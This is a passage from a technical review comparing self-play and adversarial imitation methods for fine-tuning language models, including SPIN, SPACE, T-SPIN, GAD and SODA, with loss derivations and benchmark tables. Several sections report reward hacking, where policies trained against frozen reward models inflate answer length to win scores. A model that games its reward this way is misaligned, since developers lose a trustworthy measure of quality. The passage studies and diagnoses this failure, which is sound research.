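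Results for the policy and for a separate reward model can differ sharply. In Sun and van der Schaar's harmlessness experiment, self-play left the policy's score almost unchanged, but a separate reward model trained on the same kind of pairs chose worse answers than random selection did. Li and colleagues used a separate reward network in the explicit version of their method, but their evidence that it had learned people's preferences came from the trained policy, which gave preferred answers in a held-out set higher probability than rejected ones. An SFT model did the reverse.

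*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a more direct check, which requires a separate reward model. The check tracks the learned reward, the reward model's accuracy at recognising demonstrations, and the policy's accuracy on held-out problems during training. In some runs the reward rose, or the reward model became less able to distinguish the policy's solutions from the expert's, without any lasting gain in correct answers. This happened more often when the reward model scored every token than when it scored whole solutions.

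## Self-play experiments: what happens when the negatives catch up

After a few rounds of self-play, some of the model's answers are identical to the demonstrations. In one example from *SPACE*, the prompt contains a news story about the singer Liam Payne and asks which song he dedicated to his grandfather. The base model, Mistral 7B, listed four songs. By the third round, the trained model's answer matched the demonstration word for word.

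A pair of identical answers can't teach the model to prefer one of them. *SPACE* and *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, which come from largely the same group of researchers, both report a decline in later rounds of SPIN and attribute it to this problem, but they propose different fixes.

### When both likelihoods fall

SPIN's loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities. When the two answers are identical, this difference is always zero, so the loss stays at 0.69 whatever the model does.

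Suppose the old model assigns a log-probability of −60 to a demonstration and −58 to its own answer. The table shows SPACE's loss and SPIN's loss at $\beta = 0.1$ for three possible new models.

| | Log-probability of the demonstration | Log-probability of the negative | SPIN loss | SPACE loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | −60 | −58 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| New model A | −59 | −62 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
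| New model B | −62 | −65 | 0.47 | 2.13 |
| New model C | −80 | −83 | 0.47 | 20.00 |

SPIN's loss is the same for all three new models and lower than for the old one. But model B is only 14% as likely as the old model to give the demonstration, and model C is about two billionths as likely. Models B and C lower the probability of both answers in the pair, so the total probability of all other answers must rise.

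*SPACE* tracked SPIN's implicit rewards during the first round of training and found that they fell for both demonstrations and negatives. The gap between them widened because the negatives' reward fell faster. Any fall in the demonstrations' average log-probability raises the KL divergence from the demonstrator to the model by the same amount. SPIN's average test score still rose in that round, so better test scores are not evidence that the model has come closer to the demonstrator in KL divergence.

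The fall also began in the first round, before the negatives had improved. It happens because the loss does not constrain the overall level of the rewards, so it would need fixing even if the negatives never caught up.

### Other explanations for the decline

*SPACE* argues that once the model's answers equal the demonstrations, every setting of the parameters minimises SPIN's loss, so training can end at any of them. This holds when each answer is identical to its demonstration, but not when only the distributions match. A model that matched the demonstrator's distribution perfectly would still usually write a different letter of advice from the one in the data. Chen and colleagues proved that such a model minimises SPIN's loss by staying as it is. With the logistic loss, no other distribution minimises it.

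The late decline could be ordinary overfitting to pairs that contain little signal. Each pair pushes the model to prefer one answer to the other, even if neither is systematically better. These pushes cancel out on average, but with 50,000 pairs instead of unlimited data, a large model can learn chance patterns in the sample.

*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a different explanation, that nothing in SPIN limits the size of its rewards. In its experiments, the norm of SPIN's gradient started near 10,000 and quickly collapsed to about 0.0001. Random cancellation between pairs couldn't shrink a gradient by a factor of 100 million, but a pair also contributes less to the gradient as its reward gap grows. If this alone caused the collapse, the typical gap would have grown to about 19 points. The collapse therefore suggests that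 the model had separated its training pairs too well, not that the negatives had caught up.

Differences in how later researchers ran SPIN, such as dropping older negatives, may also have caused some of the instability. Chen and colleagues, whose average score rose in every round, trained on the previous round's negatives along with the new ones and raised $\beta$ in the last round. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* trained SPIN on only the newest 50,000 negatives, and neither it nor *SPACE* describes raising $\beta$ for SPIN.

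### SPACE: classify each answer separately

SPACE keeps SPIN's rounds and its source of negatives but changes the loss. The model classifies each answer separately as a demonstration or as synthetic, meaning that the previous version of the model wrote it. With $\mu$ synthetic answers for every demonstration, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SPACE}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{1}{1+\mu e^{-r(x,y^+)}}\right] - \mu\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{1}{1+\mu^{-1}e^{r(x,y^-)}}\right], \qquad r(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)}.$$

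The first fraction is the model's estimate that a demonstration is a demonstration, and the second is its estimate that a synthetic answer is synthetic. If training hasn't changed an answer's probability, its reward $r$ is zero, and the estimated chance that it is a demonstration is 50% with $\mu = 1$ and 25% with $\mu = 3$.

This is noise-contrastive estimation with the previous model as the noise. According to the paper's proposition, the optimal reward is the log-density ratio, $\log p - \log \pi_t$, with no undetermined constant, so the loss fixes the level of each reward as well as the gap between them. In the table, models B and C have a higher loss than the old model because they make the demonstration less likely. The loss now depends on the reward even when the two answers in a pair are identical. With $\mu = 1$, the loss for such a pair is 1.39 if the answer's probability stays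 the same and 1.51 if the reward moves to 0.7 or −0.7.

*SPACE* also proves that the loss is lowest when the new model equals the demonstrator, and that a model that already matches the demonstrator stays there. The second result follows from the first and holds for SPIN too. The first gives SPACE its theoretical advantage over SPIN, because an exact round of SPACE reaches the demonstrator, whereas an exact round of SPIN at $\beta = 0.1$ overshoots it. In theory, SPACE needs only one round, and new negatives only make the density ratio easier to estimate. But both theorems assume unlimited data and a model that can represent the demonstrator, so the claim of "provably stable convergence" doesn't cover a real training run.

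The proof also shows how SPACE differs from supervised fine-tuning. An answer's contribution to the update is proportional to

$$\frac{\mu\,\pi_t(y|x)}{\pi(y|x)+\mu\,\pi_t(y|x)}\,\big(p(y|x)-\pi(y|x)\big)\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x).$$

If the fraction were always 1, the average update would be the same as in supervised fine-tuning. With $\mu = 1$, the fraction starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.12 once the new model is seven times as likely as the old one to give the answer. SPACE therefore updates the model less on demonstrations it has already learned in that round, which may limit overfitting.

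The researchers trained Mistral 7B and Zephyr-7B-SFT on 50,000 UltraChat demonstrations for five rounds. The table gives average scores on ten tests.

| | Mistral, SPIN | Mistral, SPACE | Zephyr, SPIN | Zephyr, SPACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | 48.42 | 48.42 | 44.88 | 44.88 |
| Round 1 | 48.51 | 50.18 | 46.69 | 47.42 |
| Round 2 | 47.82 | 51.48 | 47.53 | 48.06 |
| Round 3 | 49.33 | 51.83 | 48.25 | 48.46 |
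| Round 4 | 48.61 | 52.03 | 47.78 | 48.69 |
| Round 5 | 48.57 | 52.43 | 47.26 | 49.00 |

SPACE improved in every round, while SPIN peaked in the third. SPIN then lost about a point, but on Zephyr it never fell back to its starting score. On Mistral, about three quarters of SPACE's gain came from tests of school mathematics, resistance to common falsehoods, and following instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length (IFEval).

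Raising $\mu$ helped only temporarily. With three negatives per demonstration instead of one, Mistral's score rose from 50.18 to 51.25 in the first round, but both settings scored 51.83 in the third. Seven negatives did no better than three. One round with three negatives took 11.3 hours on eight H100 processors. Two rounds with one negative took 8.1 hours and reached 51.48, so generating new negatives from an improved model was a better use of computing time than generating more from the old one.

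### T-SPIN: add answers from the starting model

T-SPIN, the method in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, trains on three answers to each prompt: the demonstration $y^+$, an answer $y^-$ from the previous version of the model, and an answer $y_0$ from the initial model before any self-play. The initial model writes its answers once, and they stay in the training set. With $\ell(z) = \log(1+e^{-z})$, the loss is

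$$L_{\text{T-SPIN}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(\alpha\log\pi(y^+|x)-\alpha\log\pi(y^-|x)\big) + w\,\ell\big(\alpha\log\pi(y^-|x)-\alpha\log\pi(y_0|x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term trains the model to prefer the demonstration to its recent answer, and the second trains it to prefer its recent answer to its original one. If the recent answer is identical to the demonstration, the first term is constant but the second still has an effect. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 1 and the weight $w$ to 0.1, except in the first round, when $w$ is 0 because the previous model is the initial model.

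T-SPIN's loss also drops SPIN's reference model. SPIN's reward measures how much an answer's probability has changed from the reference model's, but the probability itself determines what the model writes. In the second round of SPIN, the demonstration had a higher reward but a lower probability than the model's own answer in nearly half the pairs. T-SPIN replaces the KL penalty in the policy's objective with an entropy term, which makes the best policy proportional to $e^{c/\alpha}$, where $c$ is the score. The score is then $\alpha\log\pi$, so a higher reward always means a higher probability. Under T-SPIN, the demonstrations stayed more probable on average than the model's answers in all three rounds tracked, whereas under SPIN they became less probable in the second and third.

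However, the mismatch is not in itself a defect. Even a perfect model would give the demonstration the lower probability in half the pairs, because its own answers would come from the same distribution as the demonstrations.

Removing the reference model also has a drawback. Unlike SPIN and SPACE, T-SPIN does not stop changing the model once it matches the demonstrator. Without the third answer, a fully optimised round gives $\pi_{t+1} \propto (p/\pi_t)^{1/\alpha}$. In the example of good, flat and broken answers, a model that already matched the demonstrator's 70%, 28% and 2% would move to one third of each at $\alpha = 1$. Adding third answers from the base model, at a weight of 0.1, would change this to 46%, 41% and 13%. The T-SPIN paper does not prove convergence, and its good results probably depend on short training runs that end well before the minimum.

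T-SPIN doesn't prevent both likelihoods from falling either. Its first term gives models A, B and C in the earlier table the same loss of 0.05, because it still depends only on a difference.

The researchers again ran five rounds on 50,000 demonstrations, but used a slightly different set of ten tests. They also trained Zephyr without the third answer.

| | Zephyr, SPIN | Zephyr, T-SPIN without third answer | Zephyr, T-SPIN | Mistral, SPIN | Mistral, T-SPIN |
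|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | 38.56 | 38.56 | 38.56 | 42.51 | 42.51 |
| Round 1 | 40.07 | 39.75 | 39.75 | 42.60 | 42.71 |
| Round 2 | 39.84 | 39.45 | 42.56 | 42.52 | 43.32 |
| Round 3 | 41.14 | 41.63 | 42.79 | 42.30 | 43.56 |
| Round 4 | 40.92 | 41.64 | 43.23 | 41.30 | 44.90 |
| Round 5 | 40.62 | 41.79 | 43.47 | 42.32 | 45.02 |

Nearly 90% of T-SPIN's gain on Zephyr came from two of the ten tests, school mathematics and IFEval. The model's IFEval score rose from only 2.76 to 31.08.

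*Triplets Better Than Pairs* claims that T-SPIN needs only a quarter as much annotated data as supervised fine-tuning. On Zephyr, two rounds of T-SPIN with 50,000 demonstrations scored 42.56, compared with 42.01 for supervised fine-tuning on all 200,000. But Zephyr's developer had already fine-tuned it on those same 200,000 conversations, so T-SPIN had the benefit of the full set. Mistral is a fairer test. Supervised fine-tuning on the full set scored 44.17, and T-SPIN passed that in its fourth round of generation and training, with 44.90. This supports the claim for one model.

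### Which change does the work

SPACE changes the loss but keeps the negatives, whereas T-SPIN changes both. Without the old answers it uses as a third answer, T-SPIN finished 1.17 points above SPIN on Zephyr. Including them added another 1.68 points, more than half of its total lead. A version that kept all three answers but restored the reference model scored lower than T-SPIN in every round.

The third answer, which comes from the initial model, helped most in the second round, by 3.1 points. The model had been through only one round of self-play by then, which doesn't fit the explanation that this answer helps once the gap between the demonstrations and the model's current answers has vanished. Perhaps the initial model's answers are useful contrasts at any stage. However, T-SPIN never compares them directly with the demonstrations, and only ranks them below the model's recent answers.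 The paper doesn't test adding them to SPIN as ordinary negatives, which would show whether this ranking matters.

SPACE's best evidence that separate classification matters comes from a self-play version of IPO, a preference-training method that aims for a fixed reward gap instead of an ever wider one but doesn't constrain the level of the rewards. After five rounds, Mistral's score was unchanged at 48.42 and Zephyr's was slightly lower than at the start, so limiting the gap was not enough to improve either model.

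But SPACE also changes the scale of the reward. It uses the plain log-ratio, which corresponds to $\beta = 1$, whereas SPIN usually starts with 0.1. The same reward requires only a tenth of the change in log-probability, so SPACE may be more stable partly because it moves the model less in each round. *SPACE* doesn't report results for SPIN at $\beta = 1$, which would separate the two effects.

Neither paper compares SPACE with T-SPIN. On the eight tests they share, Mistral averaged about 51 after five rounds of either method. Zephyr averaged 47.1 with SPACE and 48.9 with T-SPIN, but almost all of that difference comes from IFEval. Zephyr's final IFEval score after SPIN training also differed between the two papers (11.75 and 22.88), so the gap between SPACE and T-SPIN may reflect the training set-up or chance.

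Li, Zhang and colleagues independently compared SPIN and SPACE, averaging results over five random seeds. They also tested their own method, SPIF, which uses a squared loss to pull every demonstration's reward towards a fixed positive value and every negative's towards a fixed negative one. Its ideal reward is proportional to $(p-\pi_t)/(p+\pi_t)$, which is bounded. The table shows averages over their four tests of knowledge and common sense.

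| | Qwen3-4B | Mistral 7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 64.88 | 64.30 | 73.29 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 64.00 | 64.19 | 72.97 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 64.43 | 64.36 | 73.44 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 64.78 | 64.47 | 73.35 |
| SPACE, round 3 | 65.70 | 64.81 | 73.62 |
| SPIF, round 3 | 66.67 | 65.53 | 74.02 |

SPIN didn't collapse and ended about level with supervised fine-tuning, although three rounds may be too few for the decline to appear. SPACE finished between 0.3 and 0.9 points above SPIN, a much smaller lead than the 3.9 points in the SPACE paper's experiment on Mistral. These four tests leave out mathematics and instruction following, where SPACE had gained most. SPIF uses the same negatives as the other two methods, so its lead supports fixing the level of each reward.

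### Has the model matched the demonstrator?

A small reward gap after a round of training could mean that the model has matched the demonstrator, or that the reward can't detect the differences that remain. The second possibility is a particular danger in self-play, because the reward and the policy are the same network. A 7-billion-parameter model that lacks the knowledge to verify a growth forecast can't reliably write or score one.

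The published reward curves don't settle the matter. In *SPACE*, the reward gap between demonstrations and model outputs widened during each of the first three rounds, but it was measured on training pairs, which the model could have memorised. The demonstrations' rewards rose in the first round and then stayed near zero in the next two, while test scores kept improving. The researchers suggest that the model had found a good distribution and was exploring nearby. Measured by KL divergence, the model had stopped getting closer to the demonstrator, at least on the training prompts, so the later gains need another explanation.

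A developer could start by measuring the log-probability that the model assigns to demonstrations for held-out prompts. If the log-probability falls while the reward gap shrinks, the model isn't converging on the demonstrator's full range of answers. A rise would be encouraging, but the model could be matching common phrases rather than facts.

A stronger test would train a new classifier, larger than the policy, to tell fresh demonstrations from the policy's current answers, and measure its accuracy on new prompts. With 1,000 test pairs, the standard error would be about 1.6 points, so 55% accuracy would be good evidence that differences remain. Accuracy near 50% would be harder to interpret, because the classifier might miss the same differences as the policy.

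The developer could check for this by changing a fact in one fifth of the policy's answers and training the classifier again. If the original answers were indistinguishable from demonstrations, a classifier that noticed every changed fact would be right in 60% of pairs. If the classifier's accuracy stayed near 50%, the first result would be almost no evidence about whether the policy's facts are as accurate as the demonstrator's.

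## Experiments that freeze or refresh the negatives

Each round of SPIN replaces both the negatives and the reference model, and its reward is part of the policy, so its results are weak evidence about the effect of refreshing the negatives alone. Two groups tested this more directly by training a policy against a separate reward model, once with the reward model frozen after its initial training and once with it updated regularly on the policy's latest answers. In both experiments, the policy exploited the frozen reward model by writing much longer answers.

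### Generative adversarial distillation

Chi and colleagues call their method generative adversarial distillation (GAD). The reward model starts as a copy of the policy, with an extra layer that gives one score for the whole answer. Each training step then has four parts:

1. The policy writes eight answers to each of 256 prompts.
2. The reward model scores them.
3. For each prompt, the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The policy shifts probability towards answers that come out positive. This procedure is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO).
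4. The reward model takes a Bradley–Terry step on eight new pairs per prompt, each with GPT-5-Chat's demonstration as the positive and one of the policy's answers as the negative.

In the frozen comparison, the policy was first fine-tuned on the demonstrations for one pass, and a reward model was trained on the fine-tuned policy's answers for two passes. The reward model was then kept fixed while the policy trained on its scores. After about 300 steps, the policy was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, whereas GPT-5-Chat's answers on the main test averaged 329 tokens. With refreshed negatives, no sign of reward hacking was observed in a run of about 2,400 steps, including the warm-up.

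Even a perfect reward model could produce this failure if it were frozen. Suppose the demonstrator gives long answers 12% of the time and the SFT model 10%, and the reward is the exact log-density ratio. With the SFT model as the reference, the optimal policy gives long answers 12% of the time at a KL penalty weight of 1, 46% at 0.1, and almost always at 0.01. Refreshing the negatives corrects this, because when the policy overuses long answers, they become common among the negatives and their reward falls.

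Chi and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.001. GRPO rescales the scores, so the figures in the example don't carry over exactly, but the penalty can't have constrained the policy much. The experiment shows that a frozen reward fails when almost nothing else restrains the policy. Chi and colleagues don't report a frozen run with a stronger penalty, a remedy that would take less compute than refreshing the negatives.

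Refreshing the negatives didn't completely stop answers from getting longer. On the main test, answers from the five finished GAD policies averaged between 372 and 439 tokens, 13% to 33% longer than GPT-5-Chat's. For each policy, Chi and colleagues reported the saved version with the highest score among those with an acceptable answer length, so they may have left out versions with even longer answers.

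GPT-4o produces the scores by rating the policy's answer and its own reference answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. The reported score is the policy's percentage of the two ratings combined, so 50 means parity with GPT-4o. Including detail in the rating may well favour longer answers. GPT-4o also scored the 14-billion-parameter GAD policy at 52.1, above the 51.7 of the model it was imitating. Human annotators gave some independent support for GAD, preferring its answer more than half the time and the other answer less than 30% of the time in almost all comparisons with the original model or the SFT model. But the annotators didn't compare frozen with refreshed rewards.

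### What the warm-up contributes

Before the adversarial steps begin, Chi and colleagues fine-tune the policy for one pass over the demonstrations and train the reward model on the same prompts. They tested each half of this warm-up on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Training | Main test | Average of three other tests |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| GAD with the full warm-up | 50.8 | 50.0 |
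| GAD without the policy's warm-up | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| GAD without the reward model's warm-up | 49.0 | 47.7 |

Without the policy's warm-up, both networks started from the original chat model, and the score fell. Chi and colleagues attribute the drop to the large gap between the chat model's answers and the demonstrations, which makes them too easy for the reward model to tell apart. This agrees with the theory that a reward model soon stops learning from distant negatives. The evidence is modest, though, because the drop was 1.1 points on the main test but only 0.3 on the others.

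Skipping the reward model's warm-up hurt performance more, even though the policy had already been fine-tuned and its answers were closer to the demonstrations. On the three other tests, this policy scored below the original chat model, which averaged 48.3. Close negatives are evidently not enough if the policy is trained on the reward model's scores before those scores are useful.

The warm-up may also help by giving the reward model easy negatives first and harder ones later, since the reward model trains while the policy moves from the chat model towards the demonstrations. Rhodes and colleagues used intermediate distributions for a similar purpose. Chi and colleagues did not test whether the order matters.

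A larger reward model made GAD slightly worse. The 3-billion-parameter policy scored 47.8 instead of 48.9 with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, and the 7-billion-parameter policy scored 50.5 instead of 50.8 with a 14-billion-parameter one. A larger network recognises the same negatives more easily, so this could be another case of negatives that are too distant. Bou and colleagues did well with a judge larger than the policy, but they skipped updates when the judge became too accurate.

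### A reward with eight named features

Wiliński and colleagues' method, PARED, uses classifiers with only eight named features, one of which is length. They could therefore check why a classifier favoured long answers, which they couldn't read from a neural reward model. In the refreshed runs, they refitted the classifier before scoring each new batch of answers. They gave half the weight to the original pairs and half to pairs from the last 30 steps, with the newest counting most. In the frozen runs, they kept the first classifier throughout.

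A 3-billion-parameter Qwen chat model was trained with and without the length feature. The table shows how often each trained policy beat the original chat model, excluding ties, as judged by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Features | Policy starts from | Frozen reward | Refreshed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight, with length | Chat model | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Eight, with length | SFT model | 58.1% | 85.8% |
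| Seven, without length | Chat model | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| Seven, without length | SFT model | 83.7% | 84.6% |

The SFT model won 79.0% of its comparisons before any reinforcement learning. When the features included length, training on the frozen reward made it much worse, while training on the refreshed reward improved it. When the judge compared the two policies directly, the one trained with refreshed negatives won 84.2% of the time.

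Under the frozen reward, the SFT model's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. The classifier's weights explain why longer answers were rewarded. Its length feature is the number of tokens divided by 2,048. For adult readers, this feature has a weight of 2.57 and its square has a weight of 2.75. Ignoring interactions with other features, growing from 574 to 1,480 tokens adds 2.4 to the logit, which multiplies the classifier's odds that the answer is a demonstration by about 11.

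By the end, the frozen classifier scored a demonstration above a policy answer only 7.6% of the time. A developer can calculate this percentage without a judge, and a value far below 50% is a clear sign of reward hacking. In the matching run with refreshed negatives, the percentage stayed near 54%, and the average answer grew only from 553 to 648 tokens.

### Why the length feature matters

Without the length feature, the policies that started from the SFT model won 83.7% with a frozen reward and 84.6% with a refreshed one. Each figure is uncertain by about three points either way, so the difference could easily be chance. Refreshing the negatives corrected one fault, which deleting the length feature also corrects, but apparently did not make the reward better in general.

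Length was probably the easiest feature to exploit because a policy can push it so far. The helpfulness and harmlessness scores stop at 10 and the topic proportions always add up to one, but an answer can grow to the limit of 2,048 tokens, almost four times the average demonstration. A developer who trains a reward model on full text can't delete length, because the network can infer it from the text, along with many features nobody has named. Refreshing the negatives is more valuable there because the developer doesn't have to find the fault first. But a simple penalty for long answers might have achieved much of the same benefit in both experiments, and neither group reports trying one.

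Refreshing the negatives doesn't always prevent a reward model from relying on length, either. Damani and colleagues also updated their classifier during training. According to Wiliński and colleagues, the classifier relied on length when given whole stories, and training became unstable. Training was more stable when the classifier used summarised features.

The starting model also mattered. When Wiliński and colleagues started from the original chat model, the frozen reward caused no large growth in length, and the policy with refreshed negatives won only 53.4% of direct comparisons, which is too close to half to be conclusive. This is likely because the chat model's answers differed more from the demonstrations than the SFT model's did. Before policy training, the classifier scored a demonstration above the chat model's answer 83% of the time, but above the SFT model's answer only 52%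 of the time. Fine-tuning had removed most of the differences that the eight features could detect, so the frozen reward for the SFT model was probably based mainly on small or accidental ones, which 1,250 steps of policy training magnified. If so, negatives close to the demonstrations are safe only when the developer keeps refreshing them.

The comparison is well matched because each frozen run and its refreshed counterpart shared the same features, demonstrations, starting point and number of steps. But it covers only one model and one data set, and the stated uncertainty doesn't include variation between training runs. The refreshed classifier also kept half its weight on the original pairs, so the experiment can't show how a reward model trained only on the newest answers would have performed.

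The gain in win rate from 79.0% to 85.8% also didn't come from closer imitation, at least on these features. The statistical distance between the policy's features and the demonstrations' tripled while the SFT model trained on the refreshed reward. The policy may have found real improvements that the demonstrations lack, or it may have moved towards a style that Gemini rates highly.

### Recognising demonstrations and ranking answers

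PARED's classifiers were much better at recognising demonstrations than at choosing between answers. Their best-of-16 picks won 58% of decided comparisons overall, but only 54% for adult readers, which is not clearly better than chance. If the rewards and the judge's opinion of the 16 answers both follow bell curves, a 58% win rate implies a correlation of only about 0.15 between them.

One reason is that the demonstrations and the negatives came from different models. Wiliński and colleagues used answers by GPT-5.1 as demonstrations and answers by GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model, as negatives. With both audiences combined, the classifiers ranked a demonstration above a negative 87.5% of the time. This fell to 67.6% in a control experiment where GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations with the original instructions and the negatives with neutral ones. Much of the original accuracy therefore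 probably came from differences between the two models, which don't help rank answers from a single model.

GAD has a related weakness, according to Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*. GRPO compares the policy's eight answers only with each other, but the Bradley–Terry loss compares each answer only with the demonstration. If the demonstration scores 2 and two policy answers score −1 and 1, the average loss is 0.18. If both answers score 0, it is 0.13. For a given average score, the loss is lowest when all the policy's answers score the same, which leaves GRPO with no learning signal.

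The ideal log-density ratio differs between answers, so with unlimited data the reward model would score all answers equally only if the policy matched the demonstrator. But in a real batch all eight answers carry the same label, and the reward model can only learn which is better from patterns in other prompts. The differences between their rewards can then be very small, and GRPO enlarges them when it divides by the standard deviation. With two answers, a reward gap of 0.01 affects the policy as much as a gap of 5, even if the smaller gap is only noise.

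Cui and colleagues measured how often this happened while GAD trained a 3-billion-parameter policy. In about 8.5% of the groups, the spread of scores was less than 15% of the overall spread, and this share hardly changed over 1,500 steps, even though GAD refreshed the negatives at every step. They then added a second term to the reward model's loss, which pulls the scores in each group towards an evenly spread bell curve. The share of flat groups fell to between 1.3% and 1.9%, and in those that remained, all eight answers were identical. They also report better policies with several demonstrators and model families. However, the new term pulls scores towards the same spread even when all eight answers are equally good, so it could create score differences that don't reflect quality.

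A reward model's ranking of answers matters most when some are right and others wrong. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran GAD on competition mathematics with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and GPT-5.2 as the demonstrator. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics exam, accuracy rose only from 24.2% to 27.5%. When GPT-5.2 instead graded the policy's answers during training, accuracy reached 62.5%. The comparison is uneven because grading gives the policy far more information than a demonstration does, but it suggests that a reward model can be trained on the policy's newest answers and still learn little about whether they are correct.

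Hong and colleagues also tested fixed and updated versions of a different kind of reward, in which GPT-5.2 wrote a list of criteria for each problem and checked every answer against it. Accuracy reached 61.4% when GPT-5.2 wrote the lists before training, using the problem and its own solutions, and 65.0% when it was also given the policy's current answers. The difference is about one of the exam's 30 problems, and it reflects both adding policy answers and updating the lists, because the fixed lists used no policy answers. A fixed reward can evidently work well if it checks an answer's content rather than its resemblance to a demonstration.

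### Negatives drawn once, before any fine-tuning

The clearest case against constant refreshing comes from *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which used the same GPT-5-Chat demonstrations as GAD. Before any training, the original chat model wrote one answer to each prompt, and these answers remained the negatives throughout. *SODA* then fine-tuned the chat model on the demonstrations for three passes and trained it by DPO for one pass on pairs of demonstrations and original answers, with the fine-tuned model as the reference. The method has no separate reward model and takes no new samples during training.

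Across four policies and four tests, SODA scored at least as high as GAD in 15 of 16 cases, with an average lead of 0.9 points. On the main test, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 51.5 with SODA and 50.8 with GAD.

This comparison has weak controls. Chen, Wang and colleagues copied GAD's scores from the original paper instead of running it themselves. Their policies always chose the most probable next token on the test questions, while Chi and colleagues sampled with some randomness, which can lower a score. SODA's policies also had three passes of fine-tuning before training on the pairs began, compared with one for GAD. Any of these differences could explain a 0.9-point gap. SODA's results are still good evidence that fixed negatives can bring gains similar to GAD's on this test.

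A better controlled part of the work varies only the negatives. The table shows GPT-4o's scores on the main test for two 3-billion-parameter models.

| Negatives used in DPO | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| The original chat model's answers, drawn once | 49.2 | 49.1 |
| Redrawn from the policy at step 100 | 48.5 | 48.1 |
| Redrawn from the policy at step 200 | 47.8 | 47.4 |
| Answers from the other family's chat model | 48.0 | 48.2 |
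| Deliberately poor answers by GPT-4o-mini | 47.7 | 46.9 |

Refreshing lowered the score on both models, and later refreshes lowered it more. Chen, Wang and colleagues explain that the policy's newer answers are no longer reliably worse than the demonstrations, so the contrast becomes weaker. The last two rows suggest that negatives should come from the model in training rather than from another source of bad text. For DPO, the best negatives therefore seem to be the model's own answers from before training. Chen, Wang and colleagues expect the method to suit small models best, since a much larger model's first answers might already be as good as the demonstrations.

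These results don't contradict the failures of frozen reward models, because a DPO policy has fewer chances to exploit fixed pairs. A policy in reinforcement learning writes thousands of new answers, and training pushes it toward any that the reward model scores too high. In DPO, the policy trains only on existing texts, and a pair has less effect as the gap between its two implicit rewards widens. SODA is therefore evidence that a developer can do without a separate reward model, but not that a frozen one would be safe in reinforcement learning.

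In Wiliński and colleagues' experiment, the refreshed reward did slightly better than DPO on saved answers, but the uncertainty ranges overlap. The two methods also differ in much more than the age of their negatives.

Model judges decided most of these comparisons, and a one-point difference on GPT-4o's scale could reflect the judge's preference for a certain style. The growth in answer length under frozen rewards is firmer evidence, since measuring it requires only counting tokens. Tests on problems with known answers, such as Bou and colleagues' comparison of their judge with a fixed one, also avoid this difficulty.

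### Cost and partial refreshing

SODA needs much less computation than GAD. Chen, Wang and colleagues report that training a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100 processors took about 4 hours with SODA and about 40 with GAD, and that SODA used 27% less memory. Drawing the negatives took under half an hour on four processors. Chi and colleagues needed about 30 hours on 16 H100s for a 14-billion-parameter model.

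Freezing GAD's reward model would save only part of this, because it would eliminate only the reward model's updates. The policy would still have to write eight answers to every prompt, and the reward model would still have to score them. Most of SODA's saving comes from not using reinforcement learning. In PARED, refitting the classifier takes almost no compute, but a 27-billion-parameter model has to rate the helpfulness and harmlessness of every new answer whether or not the classifier is frozen.

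A developer can also refresh only some of the negatives, as in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, or refresh them only when necessary. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) describes the second approach for a model that plays chords. For the first 200 steps, the discriminator updates once for every five policy updates. After that, it updates only while the policy's recent average reward is above 1. The reward is $-\log(1-D)$, so this threshold corresponds to the discriminator giving the policy's music about a 63% chance of being real.

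## Experiments with stored and mixed negatives

A reward model can train on both old and new negatives. Developers usually do this with a replay buffer, which stores past comparisons. Each entry holds a prompt, its demonstration and an answer from an earlier version of the policy. They have to keep all three because the Bradley–Terry loss only compares answers to the same prompt.

### How a buffer works

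The developer decides how many entries the buffer holds, what share of each training batch comes from it, and which entries to drop when it is full. The simplest rule is to drop the oldest entry. If the policy adds 256 answers per step and the buffer holds 4,096, each answer then stays for 16 steps.

Another option is a reservoir, which keeps a random sample of everything the policy has written. Once the reservoir is full with $C$ outputs, the $n$th output replaces a random entry with probability $C/n$. Every output so far is equally likely to be in the reservoir, so on average half of the entries come from the first half of training.

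The reward model can learn from old answers even if the policy learns only from new ones. The reward model's loss needs only labelled pairs, and an old answer is still a valid example of what the policy once wrote. Reinforcement learning updates the policy using the scores of its current answers. To train the policy on an old answer, the developer would have to weight that answer by how much more or less likely the current policy is to give it than the earlier policy was. If the probability of every token has risen by 2%, the weight for a 300-token answer is $1.02^{300}$, or about 380, so a few old answers could dominate an update.

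Stored negatives stay out of the policy's loss only if the reward model is separate from the policy. In SPIN and other methods with an implicit reward, a stored negative enters the policy's loss, so old answers affect the policy directly.

### Learning one person's style from seven texts

Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, used stored negatives to teach a language model one person's writing style from fewer than ten demonstrations. Their method, DITTO, begins with a short round of supervised fine-tuning. The model then writes several answers to each prompt, trains on pairs with DPO, and repeats both steps. The reference model stays fixed at the SFT model. Each batch mixes three kinds of pairs:

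| Share of the batch | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | Demonstration | From the current version of the model |
| 20% | Demonstration | From an earlier version |
| 10% | From a later version | From an earlier version |

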